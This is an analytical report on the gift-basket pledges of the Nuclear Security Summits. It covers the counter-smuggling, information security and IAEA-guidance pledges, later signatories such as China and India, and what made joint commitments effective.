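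The row on national capacity is even harder to interpret. The 2012 statement credits all 19 signatories with steps taken "since or before" the 2010 summit, so there was no starting date. It adds that not every state had every capability. A country that had trained a few prosecutors years earlier could therefore be listed with one that had put radiation detectors along its borders.

A state could also sign without promising anything specific. Turkey, for example, was on three of the 2012 lists of completed actions but on none of the lists of promises.

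However, some of the reported actions were clearly new. Jordan set up a Counter Nuclear Smuggling Team in September 2013, led by the armed forces and including the intelligence service, the nuclear regulator and customs. In February 2014 it held a workshop at the Dead Sea for all the signatories. The Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* for Jordan describes a second workshop, in Amman in November 2015, on running such teams in volatile regions.

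Lithuania set up a temporary group to review how well prepared it was to deal with smuggling. The findings led to the creation in 2013 of a permanent group that coordinates 13 institutions. Lithuania also agreed a joint action plan with the United States in April 2013, but it was the 11th country to do so under an American outreach programme. Slovakia had signed a similar plan in December 2011, before the basket existed.

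The two named donors in 2014 were the United States and the United Kingdom. The United States gave $2.4 million to INTERPOL's unit on radiological and nuclear terrorism, and the United Kingdom gave £500,000 to Operation Fail Safe, an INTERPOL programme that tracks people involved in nuclear trafficking as they cross borders. The same 14 states promised resources and lessons in both 2012 and 2014.

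### The British menu of 13 actions

The information security basket was meant to keep terrorists from learning how nuclear material is stored and moved, or how to make a weapon from it. The United Kingdom had secured a brief mention of the subject in the 2010 communiqué. The UK Government's *Working together for better information security in nuclear technology* (2013) explains how officials tried to turn that mention into action.

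The UK officials looked for partners outside government because they thought scientists and companies would pay more attention to their own colleagues than to government. King's College London developed a training module, WINS produced training and guidance, and a network of academics began drafting a code of conduct for sensitive research. The officials' main regret was the name, because people often took "information security" to mean cyber security and the team felt it had wasted time explaining the difference.

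According to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit, Seoul, March 2012* (2012), the 31 original signatories committed themselves to "some or all" of 13 actions, as appropriate to their national circumstances:

1. Run a national exercise to find strengths and weaknesses in current practice.
2. Develop national guidance and a grading system, including rules on what may be public.
3. Apply IAEA guidance on computer security and on the confidentiality of nuclear information.
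4. Carry out the relevant parts of UN Security Council resolutions and export control regimes.
5. Recognise the role of industry in exchanging best practice.
6. Promote international standards on information and cyber security.
7. Develop national expertise through the IAEA's education network and other organisations.
8. Improve security culture through training centres.
9. Pass laws or regulations, where necessary, so that all nuclear industry staff undergo vetting to a high standard.
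10. Train industrial security staff to reduce insider threats.
11. Encourage ethical codes among nuclear scientists and academics.
12. Monitor and control the export of nuclear knowledge from universities.
13. Encourage professional groups that discuss and research best practice.

These items differ greatly in difficulty. Vetting everybody in a country's nuclear industry could take years and require a new law, while a government could meet the fifth item by agreeing that industry matters. Because the pledge was to carry out "some or all" of the items, two signatories could both keep it without taking any of the same actions.

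Twenty-one states and the European Union replied to the British survey of signatories. The United Kingdom published the results in an annex to the 2014 statement, which separated completed actions from those still under way. Australia had finished a framework policy on protecting sensitive information. The Arms Control Association's *Summit ‘Gift Baskets’ Seen As Key* (2014) adds that Australia was still writing guidance on classifying nuclear security information, and that Japan had included information security standards when it set up its new nuclear regulator.

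Canada and the Czech Republic were still working on national standards for protecting electronic data. Australia and the Netherlands had added cyber security to their "design basis threat", the official description of the attack a nuclear site must be able to withstand. The IAEA had identified Hungary's guidelines on protecting information systems at nuclear sites as a best practice, and Norway was reviewing its arrangements after feedback from the agency.

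Davenport describes a "high completion rate" for this basket but gives no figure. Twenty-one states replied, some of which may not have been original signatories, so at most 68% of the original group reported and at least ten states did not.

In the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* for the United Kingdom, the British government also claims that the basket's work "inspired" the IAEA's first guidance on nuclear information security, published in February 2015. This probably gives the basket too much credit. The 2012 text already refers to improved IAEA guidance as "expected", so the agency was evidently planning something before any state had signed. British support may still have helped the agency finish the guidance.

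### Whether reporting made states act

Davenport's evidence for the smuggling basket is that every participating state reported specific actions. But when the 19 original signatories signed in March 2012, all of them were already on a list of states that had acted, so the prospect of reporting back could not have influenced those actions.

The states also wrote their own entries, and nobody inspected the results. Lying was probably rare. Davenport says that research using open sources confirmed that states had reported honestly on their national pledges, and they had no obvious reason to be less honest about baskets. The bigger problem is additionality, or whether a pledge led to work that would not have happened otherwise. A menu makes this problem worse because an official can choose to report only the two of its 13 items that a ministry finished last year.

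The effect of reporting is also hard to separate from the effect of the lead states' work. Jordan held workshops and built the kind of team it wanted others to have. The United Kingdom spent years recruiting universities, companies and other governments. This work might explain any extra action by signatories as well as the published lists do.

Despite these doubts, a menu of actions can still put pressure on a state that has done nothing, because it has no item to pick. It must invent an action, leave its name off or get to work. Inventing one is risky when the claim is about a law or public body that other governments can look up, and anyone can notice a missing name. A European official who attended the Hague summit told the Arms Control Association that the reporting requirement was a "positive step for holding states accountable".

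The lists showed some gaps, including one for Jordan, the lead state. In both 2012 and 2014, Jordan was not listed among the states that had shared information on smuggling cases with partner countries, though it may have had no cases to share.

However, exposure seems to have had few consequences. All the original signatories of the information security basket except Thailand signed again in 2014, so at least nine must have signed again without having reported, and the other signatories evidently let them. Cann and colleagues name the 17 states in the smuggling basket that had acted on laws, but they don't comment on Canada's absence from the list and leave readers to work out which three states had not acted. A grid with a row for every signatory would have made the gaps much more obvious.

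The pressure also fell mainly on states with nothing to report, since a state with one respectable entry had little reason to add a second. This pressure could still be useful in a large basket, where many signatories may have joined without planning to act.

### The end of the lists

The country lists disappeared at the last summit, although Jordan still sponsored the smuggling basket, according to the White House. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Countering Nuclear Smuggling* (2016) only sets out nine actions that states' efforts "may include", from creating a national task force to reporting incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database, and does not say which states had taken any of them.

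Thirty-seven states signed this version, along with INTERPOL and the United Nations. Italy had left and 18 states had joined, including China and India. Dropping the lists may have made it easier to recruit states, but many baskets were growing by then. The information security basket had gained five states in 2014, while its members were actively reporting.

That basket did not return in 2016. Its nearest successor was the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Cyber Security* (2016), which covered the control systems of nuclear plants. Its signatories agreed to take part in two workshops, "as resources permit", and proposed to present the findings at an IAEA conference that December. A joint presentation would not show what any one government had done.

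Some governments also wanted to simplify reporting. In the *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*, 17 states pointed out that they already had to report under the treaty on physical protection and Resolution 1540. The United Kingdom, which had run the information security survey, was one of them. The group produced a single template that a state could use for several reports at once.

The last round of promises in the smuggling basket had no public check. The 2016 statement does not show whether the 15 states that had promised to review their laws, including Canada, did so.

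## Following IAEA guidance, and opening the pledges to every IAEA member

The IAEA publishes guidance on how states should protect their nuclear and radioactive material, but no state has to follow it. At The Hague in 2014, 35 states pledged in a gift basket to do so. The Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, the hosts of the first three summits, led the basket, called Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation. A Dutch official called it the "most important deliverable from the Summit", according to the Belfer Center's *Committing to Excellence in Nuclear Security* (2014). In October 2014, the Netherlands opened the pledge to every IAEA member by having the agency distribute the text.

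### What the signatories promised

Herbach (2014), in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative*, sets out the four main commitments:

1. Subscribe to the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security, a short document of general aims.
2. "Meet the intent" of the agency's more detailed recommendations, and achieve or exceed their objectives through national regulations and other measures. The recommendations cover nuclear material and facilities, radioactive material, and material outside regulatory control. The Code of Conduct on radioactive sources is on the same list.
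3. Keep improving security through self-assessments, by hosting peer reviews "periodically" and by acting on what the reviewers recommend.
4. Ensure that the managers and staff responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

The signatories also intended to do "one or more" of seven things, such as giving money to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, lending experts for peer reviews or cooperating with nearby states.

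Each signatory accepted some outside scrutiny and in return gained some assurance about the others. Frans Timmermans, the Dutch foreign minister, said the aims were to eliminate weak links in global nuclear security and build confidence in each state's measures. The guidance stayed non-binding, as the text's introduction stated, but Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, called it the "closest thing we have to international standards for nuclear security". The 35 governments had told each other they would apply it at home.

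How much states had to change depended on what "meet the intent" meant. Herbach thinks that subscribing to the principles meant making them an integral part of a country's own system, but he finds the commitment to meet the intent of the recommendations hard to define. The recommendations exist to help a state build an effective security system, so a government could claim to have met their intent because it judged its own system good enough, and nobody else had the job of checking. He warned that states might declare success "after having taken only modest steps".

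Two years later, 12 states led by Canada, an original signatory, confirmed the loose reading. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training*, they said the aim of the 2014 pledge was for states to meet the intent of the guidance "at their own discretion".

The vague wording probably helped attract signatories. Eight of the 35 had not joined the 2005 amendment that extended the treaty on physical protection to material and facilities inside a country, and seven had not joined the treaty against nuclear terrorism. For these states, a political promise to follow guidance was evidently easier to accept than a legal obligation. Herbach hoped that following the guidance would make it easier for them to join the treaties later, but warned against treating the pledge as a substitute.

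### Peer reviews, training and money

Hosting a peer review was the easiest of the four commitments to check. In the best-known type, an International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) mission, foreign experts visit at a government's request and compare its physical protection with IAEA guidance and good practice elsewhere. Herbach called such voluntary reviews the only international measure of whether states were following the guidance. He also argued that promising to host them "periodically" and act on the results implied follow-up missions to see what had changed.

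The experts' findings are confidential, however, so other governments can find out that a mission took place but learn what it found only if the host tells them. Herbach urged states to share as much as they safely could. He pointed out that very few parties to the physical protection treaty had shared information about their relevant laws, even though they already had a legal duty to do so.

Peer reviews became more common in these years. Davenport (2016), in *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone*, reports that more than 20 countries requested IPPAS missions over the course of the summits. An official from an Asian country told her that the summits had turned the missions from "a practice for states with security concerns to an accepted best practice".

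The basket caused little of this increase. Requests for missions were already rising when the 35 states signed. Indonesia requested a mission without ever signing, and China requested one about six months before it signed. The official credited the summits as a whole, which seems more accurate.

More requests for reviews also meant more work for a small pool of qualified experts. Herbach thought the signatories should prioritize lending experts, but this was only one of the seven options listed. All 35 could therefore have kept the pledge by requesting reviews without lending any experts.

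Governments could also carry out the promise of "demonstrably competent" staff in a way that outsiders can check, for example by licensing a nuclear operator only if its security managers hold a recognised certificate. WINS had already set up an academy that offered such certificates, and the 12 states in the certified training basket took up the same idea in 2016.

Signatories have been prominent among the Nuclear Security Fund's donors. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, an annual survey of nuclear policy, names 16 of the 21 countries that gave or pledged money in 2024. Of those 16, all but Pakistan had joined the pledge. Many of the 15 are wealthy states with nuclear industries and might well have given anyway. Funding also hasn't risen steadily. The IAEA had €94 million for the fund's work in 2020, €20 million in 2022, €48 million in 2023 and €28 million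 in 2024.

### Why China and India joined in 2016

China, India, Pakistan and Russia did not join the pledge in 2014. Zhang wrote in *China Should Endorse the Hague Summit Pledge to Strengthen Nuclear Security Implementation* that China gave no explanation. Herbach thought persuading these four to join should be a goal for the last summit, because wider support would help make the guidance a real international standard, even for countries outside the summits.

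Two of the four, China and India, joined in Washington. A European official told Davenport that they had "finally stepped up". China did not explain why it had stayed out or why it joined. In its national progress report, published by the Nuclear Security Summit, it said only that it welcomed the gift baskets and would formally sign up to some of them.

The same report suggests why signing had become easier for China. China had formally invited an IPPAS mission in September 2015, so it had already accepted the most intrusive part of the pledge. Its government was also reviewing new nuclear security regulations that could put the IAEA guidance into national law.

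Relations with the United States may also have mattered. China and the United States held the first round of an annual dialogue on nuclear security in February 2016, and a training centre they had built together in Beijing opened that March. According to the Belfer Center's *China Makes Significant Nuclear Security Pledges at 2016 Summit*, China also joined six of the gift baskets offered at the Washington summit.

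India's motives are better documented, though mostly by outside analysts. Shortly before the summit, The Wire's *India to Join Three Gift Baskets at Final Nuclear Security Summit* reported that the government would join baskets on smuggling, training centres and the new Contact Group. It linked this to India's wish to be seen as a responsible nuclear power while applying to join the groups of states that control nuclear exports. The pledge on IAEA guidance was not among the three, and Amandeep Singh Gill, a senior foreign ministry official, added it only when the summit was under way, so India either decided late or kept its decision quiet. According to NDTV, Gill told reporters that the pledge's signatories were "committed to holding the bar high on nuclear security".

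Rajeswari Rajagopalan makes a similar argument about exports in the Belfer Center's *India and the Nuclear Security Summit*. India wanted to join four export control regimes, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and needed to persuade their members that it looked after its material properly. She also expected India to benefit from sharing intelligence and good practice, given the threat from terrorist groups based in Pakistan. India had avoided IPPAS missions, so she considered its change of position a big step.

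The Centre for Air Power Studies (2016), an Indian think tank, gave a diplomatic reason. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has few forums for discussing nuclear matters with other governments. The summits were one of them, and in 2016 they were about to end.

India was also under pressure. The Hindu's *The need to pre-empt nuclear terrorism* described India as a "hold-out" that was frustrating Western governments. The article cited a March 2016 Harvard study reporting that American officials who had visited Indian nuclear sites ranked security there below that in Pakistan and Russia. Signing was an easy way to answer such criticism.

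Davenport's later report cites the two signatures as evidence that the summits built momentum and changed what states considered normal. The timing supports this, since both governments announced their decisions at the last summit they attended. But both also had separate reasons to sign, and China had begun to act on the pledge before joining it. The commitment was newer for India, which had a record of avoiding foreign reviewers.

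Pakistan and Russia have still not joined. But Pakistan ratified the legally binding 2005 amendment in the weeks before the 2016 summit, so its reluctance to sign the voluntary pledge can't come from a general dislike of nuclear security commitments. It may have objected to the promise of regular peer reviews, which the treaty does not require.

### Thirty-nine signatories and no reports

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014), or INFCIRC/869, names the original 35 governments. No other government joined in the first year after the agency distributed it. Jordan became the 36th signatory in November 2015, according to the White House, and the first to sign outside a summit. China and India announced in Washington that they would join and confirmed it in writing in May and June 2016, as recorded in the IAEA's *Communication of 26 May 2016 from the Permanent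 Mission* (2016) and *Communication of 20 June 2016 From the Permanent Mission of India* (2016). Switzerland joined in February 2020.

That makes 39 signatories. WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* gives a lower number because it lists the original 35 and Switzerland but omits Jordan and two nuclear-armed states, China and India. This is probably because of how the IAEA filed the notes. Switzerland's is an addendum to INFCIRC/869 and appears on the same page, while China's has its own number, INFCIRC/896, and India's has its own page. Someone who looked only at the INFCIRC/869 page would miss all three omitted countries.

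All four later signatories had attended the summits. None of the roughly 120 IAEA members that did not attend has joined, although the guidance is for all of them.

The 2014 text did not require signatories to report what they had done. In the 2016 summit's consolidated reporting basket, 17 states listed the text among the instruments without "explicit reporting requirements" and suggested that governments could report on it voluntarily. The IAEA's page for the circular shows no national reports, only the Swiss addendum.

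The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INFCIRC 869 Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* proposes actions that governments could take to carry out each commitment. But without reports, outsiders have to infer what signatories did from peer reviews, new regulations and payments to the IAEA.

### The 11 baskets that went to the IAEA

States sent 11 of the gift baskets to the IAEA in this way. By mid-2021, according to Davenport, ten of them had gained one to three signatories each, and the eleventh, the Nuclear Security Contact Group, had gained eight.

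Her range is slightly too low for two of the ten. The pledge on insider threats had gained at least four states by the end of 2020. INFCIRC/869 had also gained four, counting those that joined before or during the last summit. The table gives the latest known figures for the five circulars with full counts.

| Circular | States named at first | Joined later | Joined later from outside the summits |
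|---|---|---|---|
| Following IAEA guidance (INFCIRC/869) | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Insider threats (INFCIRC/908) | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Radioactive sources (INFCIRC/910) | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising civilian HEU (INFCIRC/912) | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Nuclear Security Contact Group | 40 | 8 | 5 |

The other six include Japan's text on transport security, Australia's on nuclear forensics and one on detecting nuclear material.

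These numbers have barely changed since 2021. Only the insider pledge is known to have grown. In March 2026 the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace found no public information on new members of the Contact Group or on specific activities by the group in recent years. It judged that the baskets had lost momentum, and even the insider group, the most active of them, had published no newsletter in 2025.

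The Contact Group's decline matters because the group was supposed to sustain the other pledges. According to The Wire, its officials were to meet in Vienna and monitor how governments carried out their summit commitments. Rajagopalan doubted from the start that such an informal arrangement would be enough, and wanted states to find a permanent institution for the work.

### Why so few outsiders joined

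Davenport's main explanation is that countries left out of the summits resented them. She quotes Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA and was then its assistant director-general for policy. He said in 2016 that it was "a problem" even to mention the summits at the agency, because delegations that had not been invited would object to taking "instructions from a club of 53 nations".

The figures in the table are consistent with this. Counting each state once for each of the five circulars, summit states that were not on the first list had 114 opportunities to join and took 15, or 13%. The 120 or so other IAEA members had about 600 opportunities and took 11, or less than 2%.

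This wide gap could have other causes, however. Many of the uninvited countries have no nuclear material and only small nuclear authorities, so their officials had less reason to study the texts. The hosts had invited states to the summits partly because nuclear security mattered to those states.

INFCIRC/869 is a good test of the resentment theory because its guidance came from the IAEA's own process, which seeks consensus among all members, rather than from the summit states. No countries outside the summits joined, even though their own experts could have helped write the guidance. If resentment was the reason, it had more to do with where the pledge came from than with the content of the guidance. The promise of regular peer reviews may also have put some governments off.

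The Contact Group attracted more outsiders than any other circular in the table, even though it was the summits' most direct successor. That seems at first to count against the theory, but the Contact Group also offered a place in the meetings where officials would discuss what came next, which the other circulars did not. Countries that disliked being left out had a reason to accept that place and to ignore a list of tasks drawn up without them.

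Davenport also accepts that some subjects were too specialised to attract many states. A country with no HEU has little to gain from a pledge to minimise it, and few countries transport nuclear material. This explains the low numbers for those two circulars. It doesn't explain why the three on radioactive sources, forensics and detection did no better, since almost every country has radioactive sources in its hospitals and smugglers can cross any border.

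The end of the summits explains the slowdown among the states that had attended them. Governments seem to have signed when they had a meeting to prepare for. Three of the four late signatures on INFCIRC/869 came between November 2015 and June 2016, around the time of the last summit. The fourth, Switzerland's, came in February 2020, the month ministers met at the IAEA to discuss nuclear security.

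The 2005 treaty amendment is a useful comparison because it was older than the summits and nobody could call it the product of a club. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 15 countries ratified it in 2016, seven in 2017, and two to five each year from 2018 to 2024. Only Mongolia ratified it in 2025, bringing the total to 137. Ratifications must have slowed partly because the most willing countries had already ratified, but probably also because the issue had lost leaders' attention.

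For countries outside the summits, though, the end of the series changed very little, since they could not have expected an invitation to the next one. Their absence from the pledges is better explained by their exclusion from the summits, the limited relevance of some texts, and how rarely anyone asked them to join. The insider pledge suggests that recruitment matters. Its leaders kept holding events open to other states, and three countries from outside the summits later signed it.

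### After the summits: ministers at the IAEA

The IAEA was the natural place to continue the work because the countries not invited to the summits were already members. The agency held its first ministerial conference on nuclear security in 2013 and has held one every four years since 2016. Ministers adopted a declaration in 2020. Bogdan Aurescu, the Romanian foreign minister and co-president of the conference, called it "concise, politically driven and forward-looking", according to Power Technology. In 2024 the delegations could not agree on a final statement.

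In an article for the tenth anniversary of the last summit, Holgate writes that attempts to bring the summits' "culture of deliverables" (the habit of arriving with something to announce) to these conferences "have foundered". She had hoped that diplomats in Vienna would keep to what their leaders had agreed at the summits, but says they did not.

The failure to agree on a statement in 2024 can't explain the loss of that habit, since voluntary pledges never depended on the common text. Davenport reports that the United States tried to continue the tradition of house gifts at the IAEA conferences, but few other states followed its example. The expectation that every delegation would bring one had disappeared.

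Holgate blames wider politics for much of this. She thinks the divide between North and South over nuclear threats may have narrowed slightly during the summits, but has since widened again. Many non-aligned states regard nuclear security as "a favor they do for the West", or believe that nuclear disarmament would remove the danger of nuclear terrorism. The IAEA's members repeated a line from earlier years in their 2025 resolution on nuclear security, that joining the relevant instruments is "a voluntary and sovereign decision".

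The summit states had expected some of these difficulties. In 2016 they agreed on action plans for the IAEA, the United Nations, INTERPOL, the Global Partnership and the Global Initiative. Davenport found mixed results. INTERPOL took significant steps to help countries counter smuggling, while the United Nations did relatively little. At the IAEA, limited funds, competing priorities and the politics around the summits slowed the work. The United States and Russia suspended the Global Initiative's meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

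Governments have still been willing to join new voluntary groups. In November 2024 the United States launched the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism to fill the gap left by the Global Initiative, and 63 countries came to its first meeting, in Bucharest, ten more than attended any Nuclear Security Summit. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace considers the forum's future uncertain because the Biden administration set it up only two months before leaving office.

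## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

Gift baskets had no fixed format, so their designs varied enough for a rough test of what made one effective. The table compares ten of them.

| Pledge | Lead state | Signatories | Deliverable | Deadline | Reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical isotopes, 2012 | Not known | 4 | European production without HEU | 2015 | No joint report | Two years late in the Netherlands, seven in Belgium |
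| High-density fuel, 2012 to 2016 | Not known | 4, then 5 | A new LEU fuel | None | Updates at later summits | Early steps done, but no qualified fuel when the summits ended |
| HEU-free countries, 2014 | Not known | 12 | A declaration of having no HEU | None for signatories | None | Already true on signing |
| Minimising HEU, 2016 | Norway | 22 | Less civilian HEU | End of 2017 for isotopes, none for reactors | Yearly form through the IAEA | Isotope deadline met or nearly met, but only two states reported |
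| Radioactive sources, 2014 | United States | 23 | Security for all Category 1 sources | End of 2016 | None required | 22 states finished or on course in March 2016, with no later count |
| Radioactive sources, 2016 | France | 28 | Encouragement of better rules and alternatives | None | Through the existing Code of Conduct | No target to measure against |
| Insider threats, 2016 | United States | 27, later 36 | An IAEA course and at least one protective measure | None | None | Active working group, but unknown effect at nuclear sites |
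| Smuggling, 2012 and 2014 | Jordan | 19, then 20 | Various national actions | Next summit | Published lists of states | Some new teams and workshops, but many actions of unclear date |
| Information security, 2012 and 2014 | United Kingdom | 31, then 35 | "Some or all" of 13 actions | None | Survey with published results | Replies from 21 states |
| IAEA guidance, 2014 | Netherlands, South Korea, United States | 35, later 39 | National rules that meet the intent of the guidance | None | None required | More peer reviews, though the rise began earlier |

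None of the ten joint statements carried a penalty for failure. They differed in almost every other way, ranging from a four-state industrial project to a general promise by 35 governments to follow guidance.

### Deadlines, deliverables and reports

Cann and colleagues reviewed 15 of the statements in March 2015 and concluded that the more successful ones had clear deliverables, follow-up among the signatories and public reporting, while those with vague commitments and unclear timetables did worse. This is the main published finding on what made a basket work. Davenport's 2024 report for the Arms Control Association repeats it, but she also co-wrote the 2015 review, so her report is not independent confirmation.

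The review came out only a year after the Hague summit, 21 months before the deadline for securing radioactive sources, and relied mainly on summit documents and accounts from officials. A more basic problem is that progress is easier to see when a statement has a clear deliverable. Cann and colleagues acknowledge that the impact of a statement without clear goals is difficult to judge. A vague basket that changed a great deal could therefore look much like one that changed nothing, and the link between clarity and success may partly reflect this difference in visibility.

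The pledges' later results are mixed. The isotope pledge was the most precise of the ten but ran years behind schedule. The 2016 HEU pledge had the most detailed reporting system, but almost nobody used it. The insider pledge has stayed active the longest, although it had neither a deadline nor a reporting requirement.

These cases don't refute the finding, because a late conversion still gets rid of the HEU, while a working group can meet for years without making any site safer. But they suggest that dates and forms achieve little unless somebody keeps working on the basket, as Jordan, the United Kingdom and the American laboratories did with theirs. Even continued work was not always enough, as Norway found with its HEU reports. Ten cases that differ in so many ways are too few to show how much each feature contributed.

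### Easy to judge and easy to keep

Discussions of "clear" commitments tend to confuse pledges that are easy to judge with pledges that are easy to keep. A pledge is easy to judge if an outsider can tell whether a state has kept it, and easy to keep if doing so takes little money, time or political effort.

The isotope pledge was hard to keep but easy to judge, since a plant either uses HEU targets or does not. The HEU-free declaration was easy to keep and easy to judge. The promise to "meet the intent" of IAEA guidance was easy to keep but hard to judge. Reducing the risk of insider theft is hard to do and hard to measure, and the signatories of the insider pledge promised something easier.

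Counting kept promises is therefore a poor way to compare gift baskets. The HEU-free declaration would score 12 out of 12, although it removed no uranium. The isotope pledge would count as a failure, although the industry it covered stopped using HEU targets.

Stricter reporting could make such counts even more misleading. Davenport thinks that states made commitments that were "achievable rather than aspirational" because they expected to report back. She considers this a strength of the summits, and a modest promise that a state keeps is worth more than an ambitious one that it ignores. But if governments respond to scrutiny by promising less, the completion rate can rise while the amount of work stays the same or falls.

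Davenport also writes that house gifts and gift baskets generally became more ambitious at each summit. Two of the longest-running baskets became less ambitious in 2016, when the text on radioactive sources no longer had a deadline and the text on smuggling no longer had lists of states.

### Whether the baskets caused action

The argument that gift baskets improved nuclear security has three premises:

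1. Signatories did what they had promised.
2. Without the summits, they would have done less or done it later.
3. The joint pledge added something that a house gift, a national law or foreign aid would not have.

Signatories seem to have kept many of their promises, at least where outsiders can check, but no overall completion rate exists for the baskets. The most detailed review of the summits is the 2018 report that includes Holgate's essay. Its profiles of the 53 states list the baskets each state joined but do not assess how fully the state carried them out.

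*Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016) gives the best account of how the summits could have sped up work. Tobey, a deputy administrator of the NNSA until 2009, writes that many security upgrades, reactor conversions and removals of material were already in progress, especially before the first summit, but lacked final approval, mainly for bureaucratic reasons. Leaders wanted something to announce at the summits, so officials had a reason to finish the paperwork by those dates. Officials also had to brief their leaders, so ministers and senior civil servants learned about the subject too.

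If Tobey is right, much of the summits' effect was to make countries act sooner. When a country shipped out HEU two years early, nobody could steal it from that country during those two years, even if the government had always meant to send it. But his account relies partly on American officials who had organised the summits and had an interest in the summits' reputation. It also applies most clearly to house gifts, since there were no gift baskets in 2010.

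The premise that the joint pledge added something is the hardest to support, because a leader's deadline works just as well on a promise one state makes alone. The premise is most convincing where the work needed partners. For example, the Netherlands Forensics Institute developed a lexicon of more than 300 terms with contributions from over two dozen countries, according to Cann and colleagues. One government could not have settled a shared vocabulary alone. But even this work began well before the basket, in response to a call for better forensics at the 2010 summit, and the 2014 statement presented tools the institute had already built.

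Sceptics can explain the same results without assuming that the baskets had any influence. A government knows its own plans, reads a text before signing it and prefers not to make promises it expects to break. States would then pledge what they already intended to do, and most pledges would succeed anyway.

Budgets and plans from before a signing could help decide between these explanations by showing what a government already intended. Comparing signatories with similar states that did not sign would show what was happening anyway. It would also help to know why reluctant states joined, why others left when the terms became stricter, and whether work slowed after the summits ended.

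Little of this evidence exists for the baskets, but the 2005 amendment to the treaty on physical protection shows what a comparison might look like. According to figures in the 2018 report, 30 summit states ratified it after the first summit began, more than 80% of those that had not yet done so. So did 52 countries outside the summits, about 40% of the rest. The gap suggests that the summits helped, but the organisers had invited many of the countries because they had nuclear material, which gave them more reason to ratify anyway.

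China and India later joined the pledge on IAEA guidance. This offers some support for the gift basket approach, especially in India's case, although both countries had other reasons to join.

The states that left the radioactive sources basket when it acquired a deadline seem to have taken the pledge seriously, since a government that thought these promises meant nothing would have had no reason to leave. They may well have been avoiding a promise they did not expect to keep, which seems at first to favour the sceptics. But this kind of selection depends on states taking the pledge seriously, as does any influence the pledge has on them.

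The loss of pace after 2016 is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the work had slowed before the summits ended. Tobey reports that nine research reactors converted from HEU to LEU between 2009 and 2014, half as many as in the previous five years, although more reactors closed and some of the remaining conversions were technically difficult. Kile cites an index that showed no improvement after 2014 in core measures such as protecting sites physically and preventing insider threats. Weeks before the last summit, the Obama administration proposed cutting funds for international nuclear security work by 24%, arguing that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended.

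Kile attributes the slowdown partly to the leaders' preference for commitments with quick results. If they did the easy things first, progress would have slowed with or without another summit.

Events outside the summits could matter more than a pledge. Belgium joined the basket on IAEA guidance in 2014, but according to Tobey, it moved to put armed guards at its nuclear facilities only after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The pledge did not specifically require armed guards, so Belgium had not broken it.

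The baskets most likely helped willing governments work together and sometimes act sooner. There is much less evidence that they made an unwilling government do anything burdensome.

### Few states or many

A lead state can usually get a precise promise from a few governments or a vague one from many. Each additional signatory has its own laws, budget and secrets, and the lead state must either accommodate them in the text or do without the signature. The 2014 pledge on radioactive sources is a partial exception. It had 23 signatories and set a date, but it let each government decide what "secure" meant.

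Countries can make precise promises more easily on nuclear security than on some other subjects. Tobey points out that a country becomes somewhat safer by protecting its material better, even if no other country follows, and gives up very little by going first. Acting alone on arms control, trade or carbon emissions can weaken a country's defences or make its industries less competitive. A small group can therefore go ahead on nuclear security without waiting for its rivals.

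The Global Health Security Agenda later borrowed the format under the name "action packages", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The incentives are similar, since a country that improves its epidemic detection benefits even if its neighbours do not improve theirs.

Medical isotopes may be an exception. Producers compete to sell to hospitals, and one that stops using HEU early pays for new equipment before its competitors do. This might be why the countries that made the 2016 pledge on HEU also tried to end trade in isotopes made with it.

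The number of states invited to a summit is separate from the number that join a basket. CSIS reports that American officials first wanted about 20 countries but invited 47 to the first meeting. That was too many for an intimate discussion, but it still left out enough states to cause resentment. CSIS argues that inviting more would have done little harm to the summits' commitments, because the most substantive ones were voluntary and the additional states could not have blocked them.

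The IAEA's 2013 conference drew 125 countries and produced a declaration with no specific commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. But that declaration needed consensus, which a gift basket does not, so the conference does not prove that baskets would fail at a larger summit. A larger summit would still have made the communiqué harder to negotiate, and fewer leaders might have come to a meeting that seemed less exclusive.

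Inviting every state would not have made unwilling ones act. Cann and colleagues warn that when states choose whether to join, the less motivated ones "fall through the cracks". This matters more for nuclear security than for many other subjects because thieves can choose the worst-protected site. If 35 countries improve their security but the least secure country does not, its material is as easy to steal as before.

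This objection has partial answers. Each site that gives up its HEU removes one target for thieves, even if the weakest site is elsewhere. Reluctant states may also join later, as India did. The communiqués, which every participant accepted, did not make unwilling states act either.

Gift baskets don't work when the result depends on a particular state that won't join. Holgate describes an attempt in 2016 to formally recognize regions that were free of HEU, such as South America and Southeast Asia. It failed because some countries wanted to keep the option of using HEU, for instance to power naval vessels. A region is only free of HEU if every country in it agrees to stay that way, so each country again has a veto.

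### Inside and outside larger institutions

Research on minilateral groups, which Davenport summarises, suggests that they do best when slow procedures hold up a larger forum, and worse when they reproduce its political divisions. The baskets fit this pattern. Governments broadly agreed that terrorists should not get nuclear material, and a small group could proceed with work on training or transport security. Governments disagreed about whether to discuss the security of nuclear weapons, and no state with nuclear weapons joined the basket on that subject.

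Groups also differ in their relationship with larger institutions. Dee (2024), in *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order*, distinguishes "inside" from "outside" groups. An inside group works within a large institution's own negotiations. The New Agenda Coalition, for example, is six countries from different regions that submit disarmament proposals to Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. An outside group meets separately and sets its own rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for exports.

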